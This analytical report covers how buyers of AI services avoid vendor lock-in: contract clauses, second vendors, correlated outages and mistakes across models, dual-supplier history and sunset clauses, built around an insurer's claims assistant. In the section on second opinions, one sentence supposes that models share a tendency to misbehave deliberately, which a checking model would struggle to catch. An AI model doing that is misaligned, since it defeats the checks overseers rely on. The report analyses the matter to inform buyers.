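The US government already requires some of these terms. The White House budget office (OMB) memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and renewals of older contracts from about the same time. These contracts must include protections against lock-in, such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract, and transparent pricing.

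Under the memo, agencies must be able to evaluate a system regularly, and their independent tests must use data they have chosen themselves. The data should resemble real use as closely as possible, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it, so that the vendor can't tune its model to the test. OMB also encourages agencies to demand that a vendor go back to the previous version if a new one doesn't perform well enough, but it doesn't require this.

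The memo has large gaps. It doesn't limit how long a switch may take or how much it may cost, and it exempts national security systems, so it wouldn't have helped the Pentagon replace Claude on its classified networks. OMB doesn't appear to have revised the memo. The OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), a May entry in a policy database, still describes it as current guidance.

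The main development since then is a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking, with public comment.

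#### Notice and time to test

The clause connects notice of a model change with access to the replacement. As Zava explains, a contractor must try to let the agency use the old and new models at once for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The agency can also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, because a test on a separate copy of the model could miss faults in the gateway.

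GSA weakened the clause during revision. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the March draft required contractors to provide this access. The final version requires only "reasonable efforts". One justification is that many contractors resell models they don't control. If the maker decides to retire a model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. An agency that bought an Anthropic model through a reseller could therefore lose about a week of a 60-day notice period.

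Contractors must also report changes that make a model less accurate or weaken its safeguards, but they have seven days after identifying a change to do so. At the insurer's volume, about 2,300 claims could go through the changed model in that week, and more if the contractor was slow to notice.

#### Logs, weights and the cost of leaving

The clause gives agencies access to a summary of an agent's recorded actions, including the sources it retrieved and the model that handled each request. A record like this could have shown that Qwen never opened the datasheets. But the clause covers only what the system already records, so Zava advises buyers to request a sample during a trial and see what is missing.

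When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete any fine-tuned weights, embeddings and search indexes it made for the government, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential data, but an agency that is moving elsewhere could lose material it still needs. Before the deletion, the agency should ask for a copy of anything it wants to keep and check that the copy works.

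Agencies can suspend use of a model at any time. If an agency ends a contract because the contractor is at fault, the contractor must cover the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the agency could recover at most $500,000.

A private insurer that spends $2 million a year has far less bargaining power than the US government, which settled for "reasonable efforts" on access to new models. The insurer may do better asking for things a vendor can supply cheaply, such as complete logs and a few weeks with both models running, than holding out for a guarantee.

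## Does a second vendor provide a real fallback?

Even with a good exit clause, the insurer needs another vendor to switch to, and "having a second vendor" can describe three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the insurer pays for | Time to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Contract only | Legal and security reviews; little or nothing each month if it pays by the request | Weeks to months |
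| Tested standby | The reviews, plus a second set of prompts and connections, a current copy of the data, and regular tests | Minutes to a day |
| Live use of both | All of that, plus daily monitoring of two systems and perhaps a lost volume discount | Seconds to minutes, if the second vendor has the capacity |

The times are rough estimates. The cheapest arrangement can be slow, as the Pentagon's experience shows. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, but the department was still testing replacements for classified systems more than three months later.

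A tested standby is a model that has recently passed the insurer's tests, using the insurer's prompts, records and tools. Running 300 test claims through it each month would cost about $5,000 at the assistant's usual $17 a claim, or 3% of the monthly bill. Staff time would probably cost more, because someone has to keep the second set of prompts and connections working and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. A standby that passed in January can fail in June even if the customer changes nothing. Ye and Lin found this when a server update broke Qwen's tool calls.

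If the insurer used both vendors live, it might send 8,000 claims a month to its main vendor and 2,000 to the other. It would pay for each claim only once, so its bill need not rise much. Its claims handlers would also learn both models' typical mistakes, which they couldn't do if the second model were only a standby. But if the main vendor failed, the second would have to handle five times its usual load. Vendors limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, so the insurer should agree a higher limit in advance and check that it works.

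Software that switches vendors automatically introduces its own faults. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several AI providers, concludes that the most dangerous ones are mostly silent, meaning the system reports success but returns corrupted content. It also describes retry storms, in which crude switching software keeps resending failed requests and spreads the overload.

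### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose each vendor is unavailable with probability *q*. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their outages, which is 0 if the outages are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Then:

probability that both are down = q² + ρq(1 − q)

The first term is the probability that both fail by coincidence, and the second is the extra probability that comes from shared causes. The second term contains q(1 − q) because that is the variance of a yes-or-no event, and multiplying it by the correlation gives the extra probability.

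If each vendor is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Probability that both are down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 27 |
| 1 | 1% | 88 |

A correlation of 0.3 between the two vendors' outages makes joint downtime about thirty times as long as it would be if the outages were independent. When the first vendor is down, the chance that the second is down too is 31%, compared with 1% under independence. The second vendor still cuts the insurer's downtime from 88 hours to 27, but with independent outages it would cut it to less than one hour.

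If outages are correlated, the insurer may benefit more from choosing a vendor with fewer shared dependencies than from choosing a slightly more reliable one. Halving each vendor's downtime cuts joint downtime by three-quarters if outages are independent, but only by about half if their correlation is 0.3.

The formula assumes that switching is instant. If the insurer takes an hour to switch, the second vendor doesn't help during outages shorter than that. The correlation of 0.3 is also an assumption. A buyer would have to estimate it from the vendors' outage histories, and joint outages are too rare to give a precise figure.

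### Why vendors go down together

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that individual outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about 34 minutes, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners" as well. Some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

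Those partners show that companies competing for customers can depend on the same building. But no public information confirms that the three outages had a common cause, and two of the companies gave explanations that sound unrelated. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) concludes that switching models does little good when several services fail together, whatever the reason.

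The cause was clearer on 18 November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, which routes and protects traffic for millions of websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreliable. The Day After AI's *Cloudflare Outage* traces the fault to a routine change in database permissions that Cloudflare made 23 minutes before the errors began. Customers could lose access to both vendors' models even if the models themselves were working.

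The insurer could create a similar weakness itself by reaching both vendors through one gateway or one cloud platform. Vendors can also depend on the same chipmakers, although a chip shortage would be more likely to raise prices and limit capacity everywhere than to cause a sudden outage. A large outage at one vendor might also send its customers to rivals all at once, just when the insurer needs the spare capacity.

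Short outages pose little threat to this insurer. It handles about 14 claims an hour, so three and a half hours without the assistant would delay fewer than 50 of them. A hospital or a trading desk might not be able to wait that long. Losing a vendor for weeks would be a bigger threat to the insurer, and the cause of a long interruption can also affect both vendors. A second American vendor would have been poor protection against the kind of order that took Fable 5 off the market, because the US government had asked OpenAI to restrict its newest model too. An open-weight model on the insurer's own servers would have been better protection, because no vendor could have switched it off remotely.

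### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model may be available and still get the same insurance claims wrong. This matters a lot if the insurer is leaving its first vendor because the model made bad decisions, or if it uses the second model to check the first. It matters little if the insurer is leaving over price or an outage. Similar mistakes might even be convenient then, since the claims handlers would already know where to look.

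#### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of a program and a majority vote decides the output, in the hope that the teams' mistakes won't coincide. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

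Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, including programs from different universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes on the same parts.

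Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Working from the original specification, the agents produced 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. Programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

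Buying from different suppliers only partly prevented shared failures. Among pairs of programs in which both sometimes failed, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%).

Voting still reduced failures. Groups of three programs averaged 131 failures, against 387 for a single program, and the worst group failed 419 times, against 10,469 for the worst single program. That one program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain on a wider set of tasks. Across 224 programming problems and twelve models, a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44%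 of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

#### Answers from different models

For ordinary questions, the broadest comparison is in Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would presumably fall for them too.

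Kim and colleagues also looked at which factors are associated with this agreement. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. One pair, from Google and the smaller company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. For the purpose of avoiding shared mistakes, a customer who signed with both companies would in effect have had a single model.

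Models from different vendors could make the same mistakes for several reasons. Vendors train on much of the same public text, and some developers train new models on an older model's output. A vendor may also license or adapt another company's model without advertising it. Customers usually can't see any of this, so they have to infer it from the mistakes the models share.

Tests of newer models also mostly find that errors are correlated across vendors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two answers was better. Errors by leading models from different vendors had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude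 and Gemini, and compared it with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that 0.77 is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

There is at least one clear exception. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had almost unrelated error patterns across 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the correlation between the same two vendors' models was 0.74 for forecasting. The correlation evidently depends on the task and the model versions, so the insurer would have to measure it by running both models on its own test claims and comparing their errors.

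#### What shared mistakes do to a second opinion

The formula for joint outages also works for joint mistakes. Suppose the insurer sends every claim to two models, each of which wrongly approves or refuses 5% of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 25 claims a month. With a correlation of 0.42, both would be wrong on about 225. When the only choices are to approve or refuse, their answers always match if both are wrong, so comparing them would never reveal these mistakes. The comparison would flag about 275 of the first model's 500 monthly mistakes, instead of the 475 it would flag if mistakes were independent.

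At a correlation of 0.07 it would flag about 440, which is an argument for choosing an open-weight model as the checker. However, the open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were less accurate than the leading models on one of its two main tests, though the leading models had little advantage on the other. A less accurate checker raises more false alarms. A shared tendency to misbehave deliberately would be harder to catch than either kind of honest mistake.

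Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) explains that a system that always returns an answer from one of its models can't be right when all of them are wrong, however cleverly it chooses. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. A prediction based on the correlations between pairs of models gave only 2.3%. A buyer with three or more vendors therefore can't work out how often all of them will fail together from how often each pair does.

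The 5.2% amounts to 17 problems, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. These are school competition problems that leading models usually find easy, so the answer key may be wrong for some of the problems that every model failed. Chen also tested routers, programs that predict which model will do best on each question, and none did clearly better than always using the best single model. One router, itself a language model, picked the same model every time.

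For the insurer, this makes a second vendor more useful as a substitute than as a supervisor, because a substitute only has to do the work well enough when the first model is unavailable.

### Earlier buyers who paid for two suppliers

#### Fighter engines

From 1984 to 1994, Pratt & Whitney's F100 and General Electric's F110 engines competed every year for US Air Force orders to power the F-16 and F-15 fighters (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The contest became known as the Great Engine War. Both companies kept their production lines running, so the Air Force could shift its orders from one year to the next, and a fault in one engine would ground only part of the fleet.

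Congress wanted the same arrangement for the F-35, whose engine was Pratt & Whitney's F135. General Electric and Rolls-Royce developed the alternative, the F136. *F-35 alternate engine program* (2011), a copy of a congressional research summary, reports that Congress had provided about $2.5 billion by 2009 and that finishing development would cost another $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. The administration tried to end the programme four years running, and Congress refused each time. Congress then agreed not to fund it for 2011, and the programme ended that April.

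The argument was mostly about whether competition would save enough to pay for the second engine. In 2010 GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog, estimated that relying on one engine would cost another $62.5 billion and that having two would require an additional investment of $4.5 billion to $5.7 billion. Competition would have to cut costs by 10.1% to 12.6% to recover that investment. This is more than the 7% to 9% you get by dividing the investment by the cost, presumably because the investment comes years before the savings. GAO thought the required savings were realistic because the Air Force had projected savings at least that large from the first four years of the F-16 competition.

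Others did not. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Still a Question of Short-term Economics* reports that the Pentagon's cost analysts forecast no net saving. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation working for the Pentagon, calculated that costs would have to fall by about 18% to break even. After the cancellation, GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) called the business case an unanswered question, and the Pentagon repeated that it couldn't afford the up-front cost.

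These sums leave out the reason the insurer would want a second vendor. GAO listed readiness and a more responsive contractor among the benefits it couldn't quantify, and the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* described the risk that a fault in a single engine design could ground the whole fleet. That happened in July 2014, after an F135 caught fire before take-off. The F136 could hardly have prevented it, because the Pentagon, in an estimate that GAO examined, hadn't expected engine competition to begin until 2017. A second supplier often takes years to become useful, and a buyer that cancels before then may already have spent most of the money without gaining any protection.

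#### Crew capsules

NASA got the protection it paid for. In 2014 it gave Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion, each to build a capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX's Dragon first carried a crew in 2020. Boeing's Starliner followed in June 2024, carrying two astronauts on a test flight planned to last about a week.

On the way to the station, several of Starliner's thrusters failed and helium leaked from its propulsion system. In August NASA decided that bringing the crew home in Starliner was too risky, and it landed safely without them in September. The next Dragon launched with two empty seats for them, and they returned in it in March 2025, after more than nine months in space.

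This worked because Dragon was already flying regularly and both capsules could dock at the same station. They also had different designs and flew on different rockets, so a fault in one was unlikely to affect the other. Even so, the astronauts' Boeing spacesuits didn't work with Dragon, and two other astronauts lost their places on the flight to make room for them. The wait was long partly because NASA fitted the return into its normal crew schedule. In case of an emergency, it had improvised places for them in a Dragon already docked at the station.

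The second contract added billions of dollars to the cost, and in 2019 NASA's inspector general estimated that a seat would cost about $90 million on Starliner and $55 million on Dragon. But NASA couldn't have known in 2014 which supplier it would need. Boeing was the more established company and received the larger contract. If NASA had chosen Boeing alone, it would have had no American capsule to send. In November 2025 NASA cut its firm order for Starliner flights from six to four and decided that the next would carry only cargo, so it was still relying on one supplier for American crew flights.

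AI customers like the insurer get a better bargain in one respect, because rival vendors have already built their models and the customer doesn't have to pay to develop a second one. The insurer still has to pay to connect, test and maintain the second model, but it may get a discount from its current vendor by threatening to leave. A 3% discount would cover the cost of the monthly test claims, though probably not the staff time.

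### How many AI customers use several vendors?

Many large companies appear to use several AI vendors. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) includes a chart showing the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models rising from 68% to 81%. This evidence is weak because the source is a company founder's opinion piece against dependence on AI vendors, and surveys of this kind tend to reach the companies keenest on AI.

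Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how many of those companies have a fallback. A company might use one model for programming, another for customer service and a third for searching documents, with no substitute ready for any of them. It might also rent all three through a single cloud platform, so it could lose them all at once. Some buyers want several models for a different reason. According to Vincent, the Pentagon's technology chief worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its rivals.

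Less evidence is available on whether customers move work between vendors, and it suggests that few do. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported from a 2025 survey that 11% of companies had changed AI vendor in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing vendor. This is also an industry survey, but it matches Kim's GitHub data, in which few developers changed provider and somewhat more added a second one. Neither source shows how many of the added vendors could have taken over the whole job. A company can test its own second vendor by sending it a full day's work.

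## Do expiry dates on AI authorisations force a real decision?

A second vendor gives the insurer an alternative, but nothing obliges anyone to consider switching. An AI deployment normally continues until somebody decides to stop it, and that person has to make the case and take the blame if the replacement disappoints. Under a sunset clause, the deployment ends on a set date unless somebody decides to continue it.

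Suppose the insurer's board authorises the claims assistant for two years. The assistant then loses its permission to handle claims unless the board has voted to renew it. Whether that vote is more than a formality depends on how the board wrote the expiry clause and whether the insurer could handle claims without the assistant.

### Choices in writing a sunset clause

A short term lets the board reconsider more often, but each renewal takes preparation, and people who renew the same authorisation every month soon stop reading it. A long term allows more evidence to build up, but it also gives the claims handlers time to forget how they worked before the AI.

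The head of claims knows the most about the assistant but would also have to deal with the disruption if it were removed. The board should therefore consult the claims department but keep the vote for itself.

The expiry clause should state what evidence is due and who collects it. If the evidence covers only the current assistant, the board may learn that it works but not whether something else would work better. The evidence should not come mainly from the vendor or the assistant itself, and it has to arrive early enough to act on. A switch under the EU Data Act can take nine months, so a board that sees the results six weeks before expiry has little choice left.

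When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The deployment ends if the department must show that the assistant is worth keeping, but it is renewed if critics must show that the assistant does harm.

The decision may also come late, and US law generally protects the licence holder when it does. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency is considering a renewal application that the holder made on time. This is fair to a business that did nothing wrong, but it allows an agency to prolong a licence for years by not deciding. A stricter rule would require an immediate stop at expiry, but nobody will believe it will be enforced if there is no other way to process 10,000 claims a month.

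### Time limits that already apply to AI

| | EU AI Act certificate | US authorisation to operate | Utah pilot agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual or longest term | Four or five years, depending on the type of system | Usually three years, or open-ended with continuous monitoring | 12 months, plus one extension of 12 |
| Who decides on renewal | An independent assessor | A senior official at the agency that uses the system | The state's AI policy office |
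| What renewal requires | A new assessment | Up-to-date security tests and a list of known weaknesses | A request from the company |
| If nobody renews | The certificate lapses | The system should stop | The ordinary rules apply again |

Article 44 of the EU's AI Act limits certificates to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and to four years for the other high-risk uses the Act lists. The provider can renew a certificate any number of times but must pass a new assessment each time. The assessor can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

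Few deployments will ever need a certificate. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, Article 43 lets providers assess themselves, and a self-assessment has no expiry date. The list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims handling, so the insurer's assistant would probably never hold a certificate. No certificate has come up for renewal yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. At renewal, the assessor will check whether the system still complies with the Act, but Article 44 doesn't require anyone to consider whether a particular customer should still be using it.

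An authorisation to operate is a US federal official's written acceptance of the risk of running a computer system, AI or otherwise. The security review that slowed down Claude's replacements at the Pentagon leads to such an authorisation. Agencies used to have to renew these authorisations every three years, but since 2016 they have been able to replace the fixed date with continuous monitoring. This may well catch security faults sooner, but it also removes the only date on which someone had to sign for the system again.

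The fixed dates didn't always force a decision. In 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, found that 11 of the 21 systems due for reauthorisation that year were running without a valid authorisation, and recommended that the agency consider shutting such systems down. The agency kept them running, and in April 2015 its technology office extended every authorisation that had expired or would expire by the end of September 2016. These were ordinary databases, but an agency that depends on an AI system would also be tempted to extend its authorisation rather than shut it down.

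Utah's limits are tighter. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets the state relax particular rules for one company for 12 months and extend that once for another 12. Under such an agreement, a company called Doctronic began a pilot in which its AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. A company that wants to continue after two years needs a change in the law, which is a much bigger request than another extension. Refusing would also cause little disruption for now, because doctors still renew prescriptions in the usual way. The pilots are too recent to show what Utah will do, but the Act's own history isn't encouraging, because lawmakers postponed its expiry from May 2025 to July 2027.

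### The French trial of algorithmic video surveillance

A French law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics let police, fire services and transport operators run AI software on live surveillance footage. The software looked for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires and overcrowding, and alerted a human operator. The law banned facial recognition and limited the trial to sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use for a month at a time.

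The end date changed twice. According to Revue Politique et Parlementaire, the data protection authority, CNIL, reviewed a draft with an end date of 31 December 2024, the bill then proposed 30 June 2025, and lawmakers settled on 31 March 2025.

#### The evaluation

The law required an evaluation by the end of 2024, three months before the trial was due to stop. An independent committee delivered it in January 2025. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) describes the software's practical value as "limited but real" and reports no breach of civil liberties in the trial as run. It doesn't examine alternative technologies, and it leaves politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make the system permanent.

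Four organisations had used the software 47 times, on about 800 cameras, at a cost of about €900,000, according to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025). It was fairly good at detecting intruders, people moving the wrong way and dense crowds, and very poor at detecting fires and falls. Its alerts led to eight interventions on the ground, one by the Paris police and seven by the national railway. That is more than €110,000 per intervention, though the senators pointed out that an alert can help an operator even if no one is sent out.

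The conditions of the trial also made it hard to learn anything. There were so many police on the streets during the Olympics that the software could add little, and most of the other events lasted only two or three days. On 19 February 2025, six weeks before the end date, the senators concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. They recommended an extension, which all four organisations wanted.

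That recommendation is defensible. The senators praised the trial as a genuine experiment, which they considered rare, and wanted proof of effectiveness before any permanent authorisation. But they didn't ask for proof before an extension, so inconclusive results were enough to continue. The organisations using the software therefore had little to lose from another inconclusive trial.

#### The extensions

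| Date | Event | End date of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Law on the 2024 Olympics | 31 March 2025 |
| April 2025 | Constitutional Council strikes out an extension to December 2027 | Already passed |
| March 2026 | Law on the 2030 Winter Olympics | 31 December 2027 |
| Summer 2026 | Security law known as RIPOST | End of 2030 |

The government first tried to extend the trial through a bill on public transport security. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)* moved the end date to 31 December 2027 and the next evaluation to September 2027. The trial had already expired when the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025. The Council ruled that the extension had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill, according to a submission on another law by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025).

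The software had no legal basis for almost a year. The sunset clause worked in the sense that the authorisation ended on its date and parliament had to pass a new law to restore it. But the authorisation lapsed for a procedural reason, after the lower house had already voted to continue it.

The law of 20 March 2026 revived the trial as part of preparations for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The rapporteur for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, argued that there had been too little time before the 2024 Games, including for this software. The new end date still fell about two years before the 2030 Games.

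Four months later, parliament moved the date again. In *Amendement n° CL513*, K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), two members of the lower house, objected that the software had mistaken street furniture and homeless people for abandoned luggage in stations, and that no public or scientific evidence showed that it worked. In June, a committee adopted their proposal to delete the extension. In July, the government restored it through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), which also moved the evaluation from 2027 to 2030. Parliament extended the trial before receiving the evaluation that was supposed to inform the decision.

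The Constitutional Council upheld most of the RIPOST law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) says the surviving article extends the trial from events to buildings and public places at particular risk, which the interior minister will list. Permits can now last three months, and authorities can renew them for as long as the threat lasts. The group, which campaigns against the technology, calls this a strategy of small steps towards permanent surveillance. A trial planned for less than two years will have stretched over more than seven. That fits the group's description, but it would also fit a government that kept underestimating how long a fair test takes.

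The July amendment had been looser for permanently exposed sites, where it let a permit last as long as the permission for the cameras themselves. Either parliament tightened this before the final vote or La Quadrature du Net's summary leaves it out. As a useful safeguard, the amendment also required suspending a permit as soon as the conditions for granting it no longer held.

The same law contains a better-timed trial. Article 43 of the final text from the Assemblée nationale lets train operators film the track ahead for three years and requires an evaluation within two. Parliament will have about a year to act on the findings, four times as long as it had with the surveillance software.

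### What happened at older renewals

#### Cable television

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a city could auction the right to be the only supplier of a service instead of regulating a monopoly's prices. Companies would compete for the contract by offering better terms. Later writers proposed repeating the auction at intervals, so that a supplier that performed badly would lose to a rival. American cities awarded cable television franchises (licences to serve a particular area) in roughly this way.

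In *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), Oliver Williamson explained why bidders for a franchise would not compete on equal terms at renewal, even if the auction took place on schedule. The bidders start out roughly equal, but the winner then lays cables, trains staff and learns how the local system behaves. At renewal, a rival must either build a second network or buy the existing one, and the two companies will argue about its value using accounts that the incumbent has kept. The staff's experience is even harder to transfer. City officials have also got used to working with the incumbent, and replacing it would mean admitting that they chose badly.

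Williamson's example was Oakland, California, which awarded its franchise in 1970 to a company offering basic service for $1.70 a month, about half the next-lowest bid. The company fell behind on construction and asked for easier terms. The city renegotiated because replacing the company risked a legal fight and further delay.

The argument fits AI deployments well. Prompts, connectors and memory correspond to the cables, and the handlers' knowledge of the model's typical mistakes corresponds to the staff's experience. Export rights and portable designs would let the customer keep prompts, connectors and memory that the incumbent would otherwise control, but they would help much less with the handlers' knowledge.

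Mark Zupan's 1989 study of cable franchise renewals is usually cited as finding that cities replaced the operator in seven of 3,516 cases, or about one in 500. The count can't show how many of the other cities were satisfied, or how many operators improved their offers because they feared losing. Still, one would expect operators to be replaced more often if this were a serious possibility.

Williamson's mechanism is also only part of the explanation. Cities that shielded an incumbent from competition could share in its monopoly profits, according to *Video Killed the Franchise Star* (2006). A FindLaw guide for local governments says that renewal negotiations are often a "war of attrition" and that cities are tempted to accept a weak proposal to avoid the trouble. Federal law then strengthened the incumbent's position. The renewal process in the Cable Act of 1984 is meant to protect the incumbent's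 rights as well as the community's needs, according to the *Cable Franchise Renewal Fact Sheet* (2018) from the Town of Carlisle, Massachusetts. Under the Act's formal procedure, a city can refuse renewal only on specified grounds, such as poor service or a serious breach of the franchise, and these don't include a better offer from a rival.

#### Pesticides

The EU approves the active substances in pesticides for up to ten years at first and usually up to 15 on renewal. A manufacturer has to apply for renewal three years before the approval expires. If the review runs late for reasons outside the manufacturer's control, the European Commission postpones the expiry date.

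These postponements have become common. The first approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in 2012. The EU moved the date to 2015, then to 2016 and then to 2017, when it renewed the approval for five years. The next review also ran late, so the EU added a year, then renewed the approval for ten years in 2023. In November 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission couldn't grant such extensions automatically. The following month the Commission proposed removing the expiry dates for most substances and choosing which ones to review. That would save a lot of work on substances nobody is worried about, but a review would once again happen only if someone decided to start it.

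#### Cases where expiry changed something

Some pesticides did lose their approval. In January 2020 the EU refused to renew the approval of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, after extending it several times. The EU's food safety agency had been unable to set any safe level of exposure.

Another example is Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An independent federal oversight board reported that it could find no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The section expired on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored it the next day in a law that ended bulk collection. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records and the agency had to request specific ones. Congress let the section lapse in March 2020.

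Both decisions followed damaging evidence from a body that didn't run the programme or sell the product. Substitutes were also available in both cases, since farmers could use other insecticides and phone companies already held the records. These examples were picked because something changed, so they can't show how often that happens, but they suggest what makes it possible.

### When a refusal is credible

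A board that cares only about cost should refuse renewal if:

yearly gain from the alternative × years the gain lasts > switching cost

Suppose a second vendor would save the insurer $300,000 a year for two years, or $600,000 in total, through lower fees and fewer mistakes. If switching costs $400,000, the insurer would come out $200,000 ahead, so the board should refuse to renew. If switching costs $900,000, the board should renew, even though the other vendor is better.

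The board seldom knows the switching cost in advance, so an untested fallback can lead it to renew even when switching would be better. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the fallback works and the switch costs $400,000, and a 30% chance that it fails in service and the cost rises to $2 million. The expected cost is $880,000, which exceeds the $600,000 benefit of switching, so the board renews. If a $50,000 test could show whether the fallback works, the board would switch after a pass, gaining $200,000 before the cost of the test. After a fail, it would renew and lose only the $50,000. On average the insurer would gain $90,000 after paying for the test, and there would be a 70% chance that the expiry date led to a change of vendor.

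The incumbent vendor can do this calculation too. If the expected switching cost is $880,000, the vendor could charge up to $440,000 a year more than an equally good rival over a two-year term before the insurer had reason to leave. With a proven fallback, the expected cost falls to $400,000 and the limit to $200,000 a year. A test can therefore recover its cost through a lower price even if the insurer stays.

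An expiry date without a tested fallback tends to lead to automatic renewal, because the board can't responsibly stop the assistant on the day without knowing what would happen to the claims. Everyone involved, including the vendor, knows this well before the vote. Switching drills matter here mainly because they replace the board's guess about the effect on claims with a measured figure.

However, having an easy alternative doesn't guarantee a real decision. In the French trial, operators could go back to watching their screens unaided, so stopping must have caused little disruption, and the legal basis did lapse for most of a year. Parliament extended the trial anyway. Politicians may be blamed for the next attack if they end a security measure, but they risk little personally by extending it for three years. Managers face a milder version of this imbalance when they decide whether to keep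 an AI system that seems to be working.

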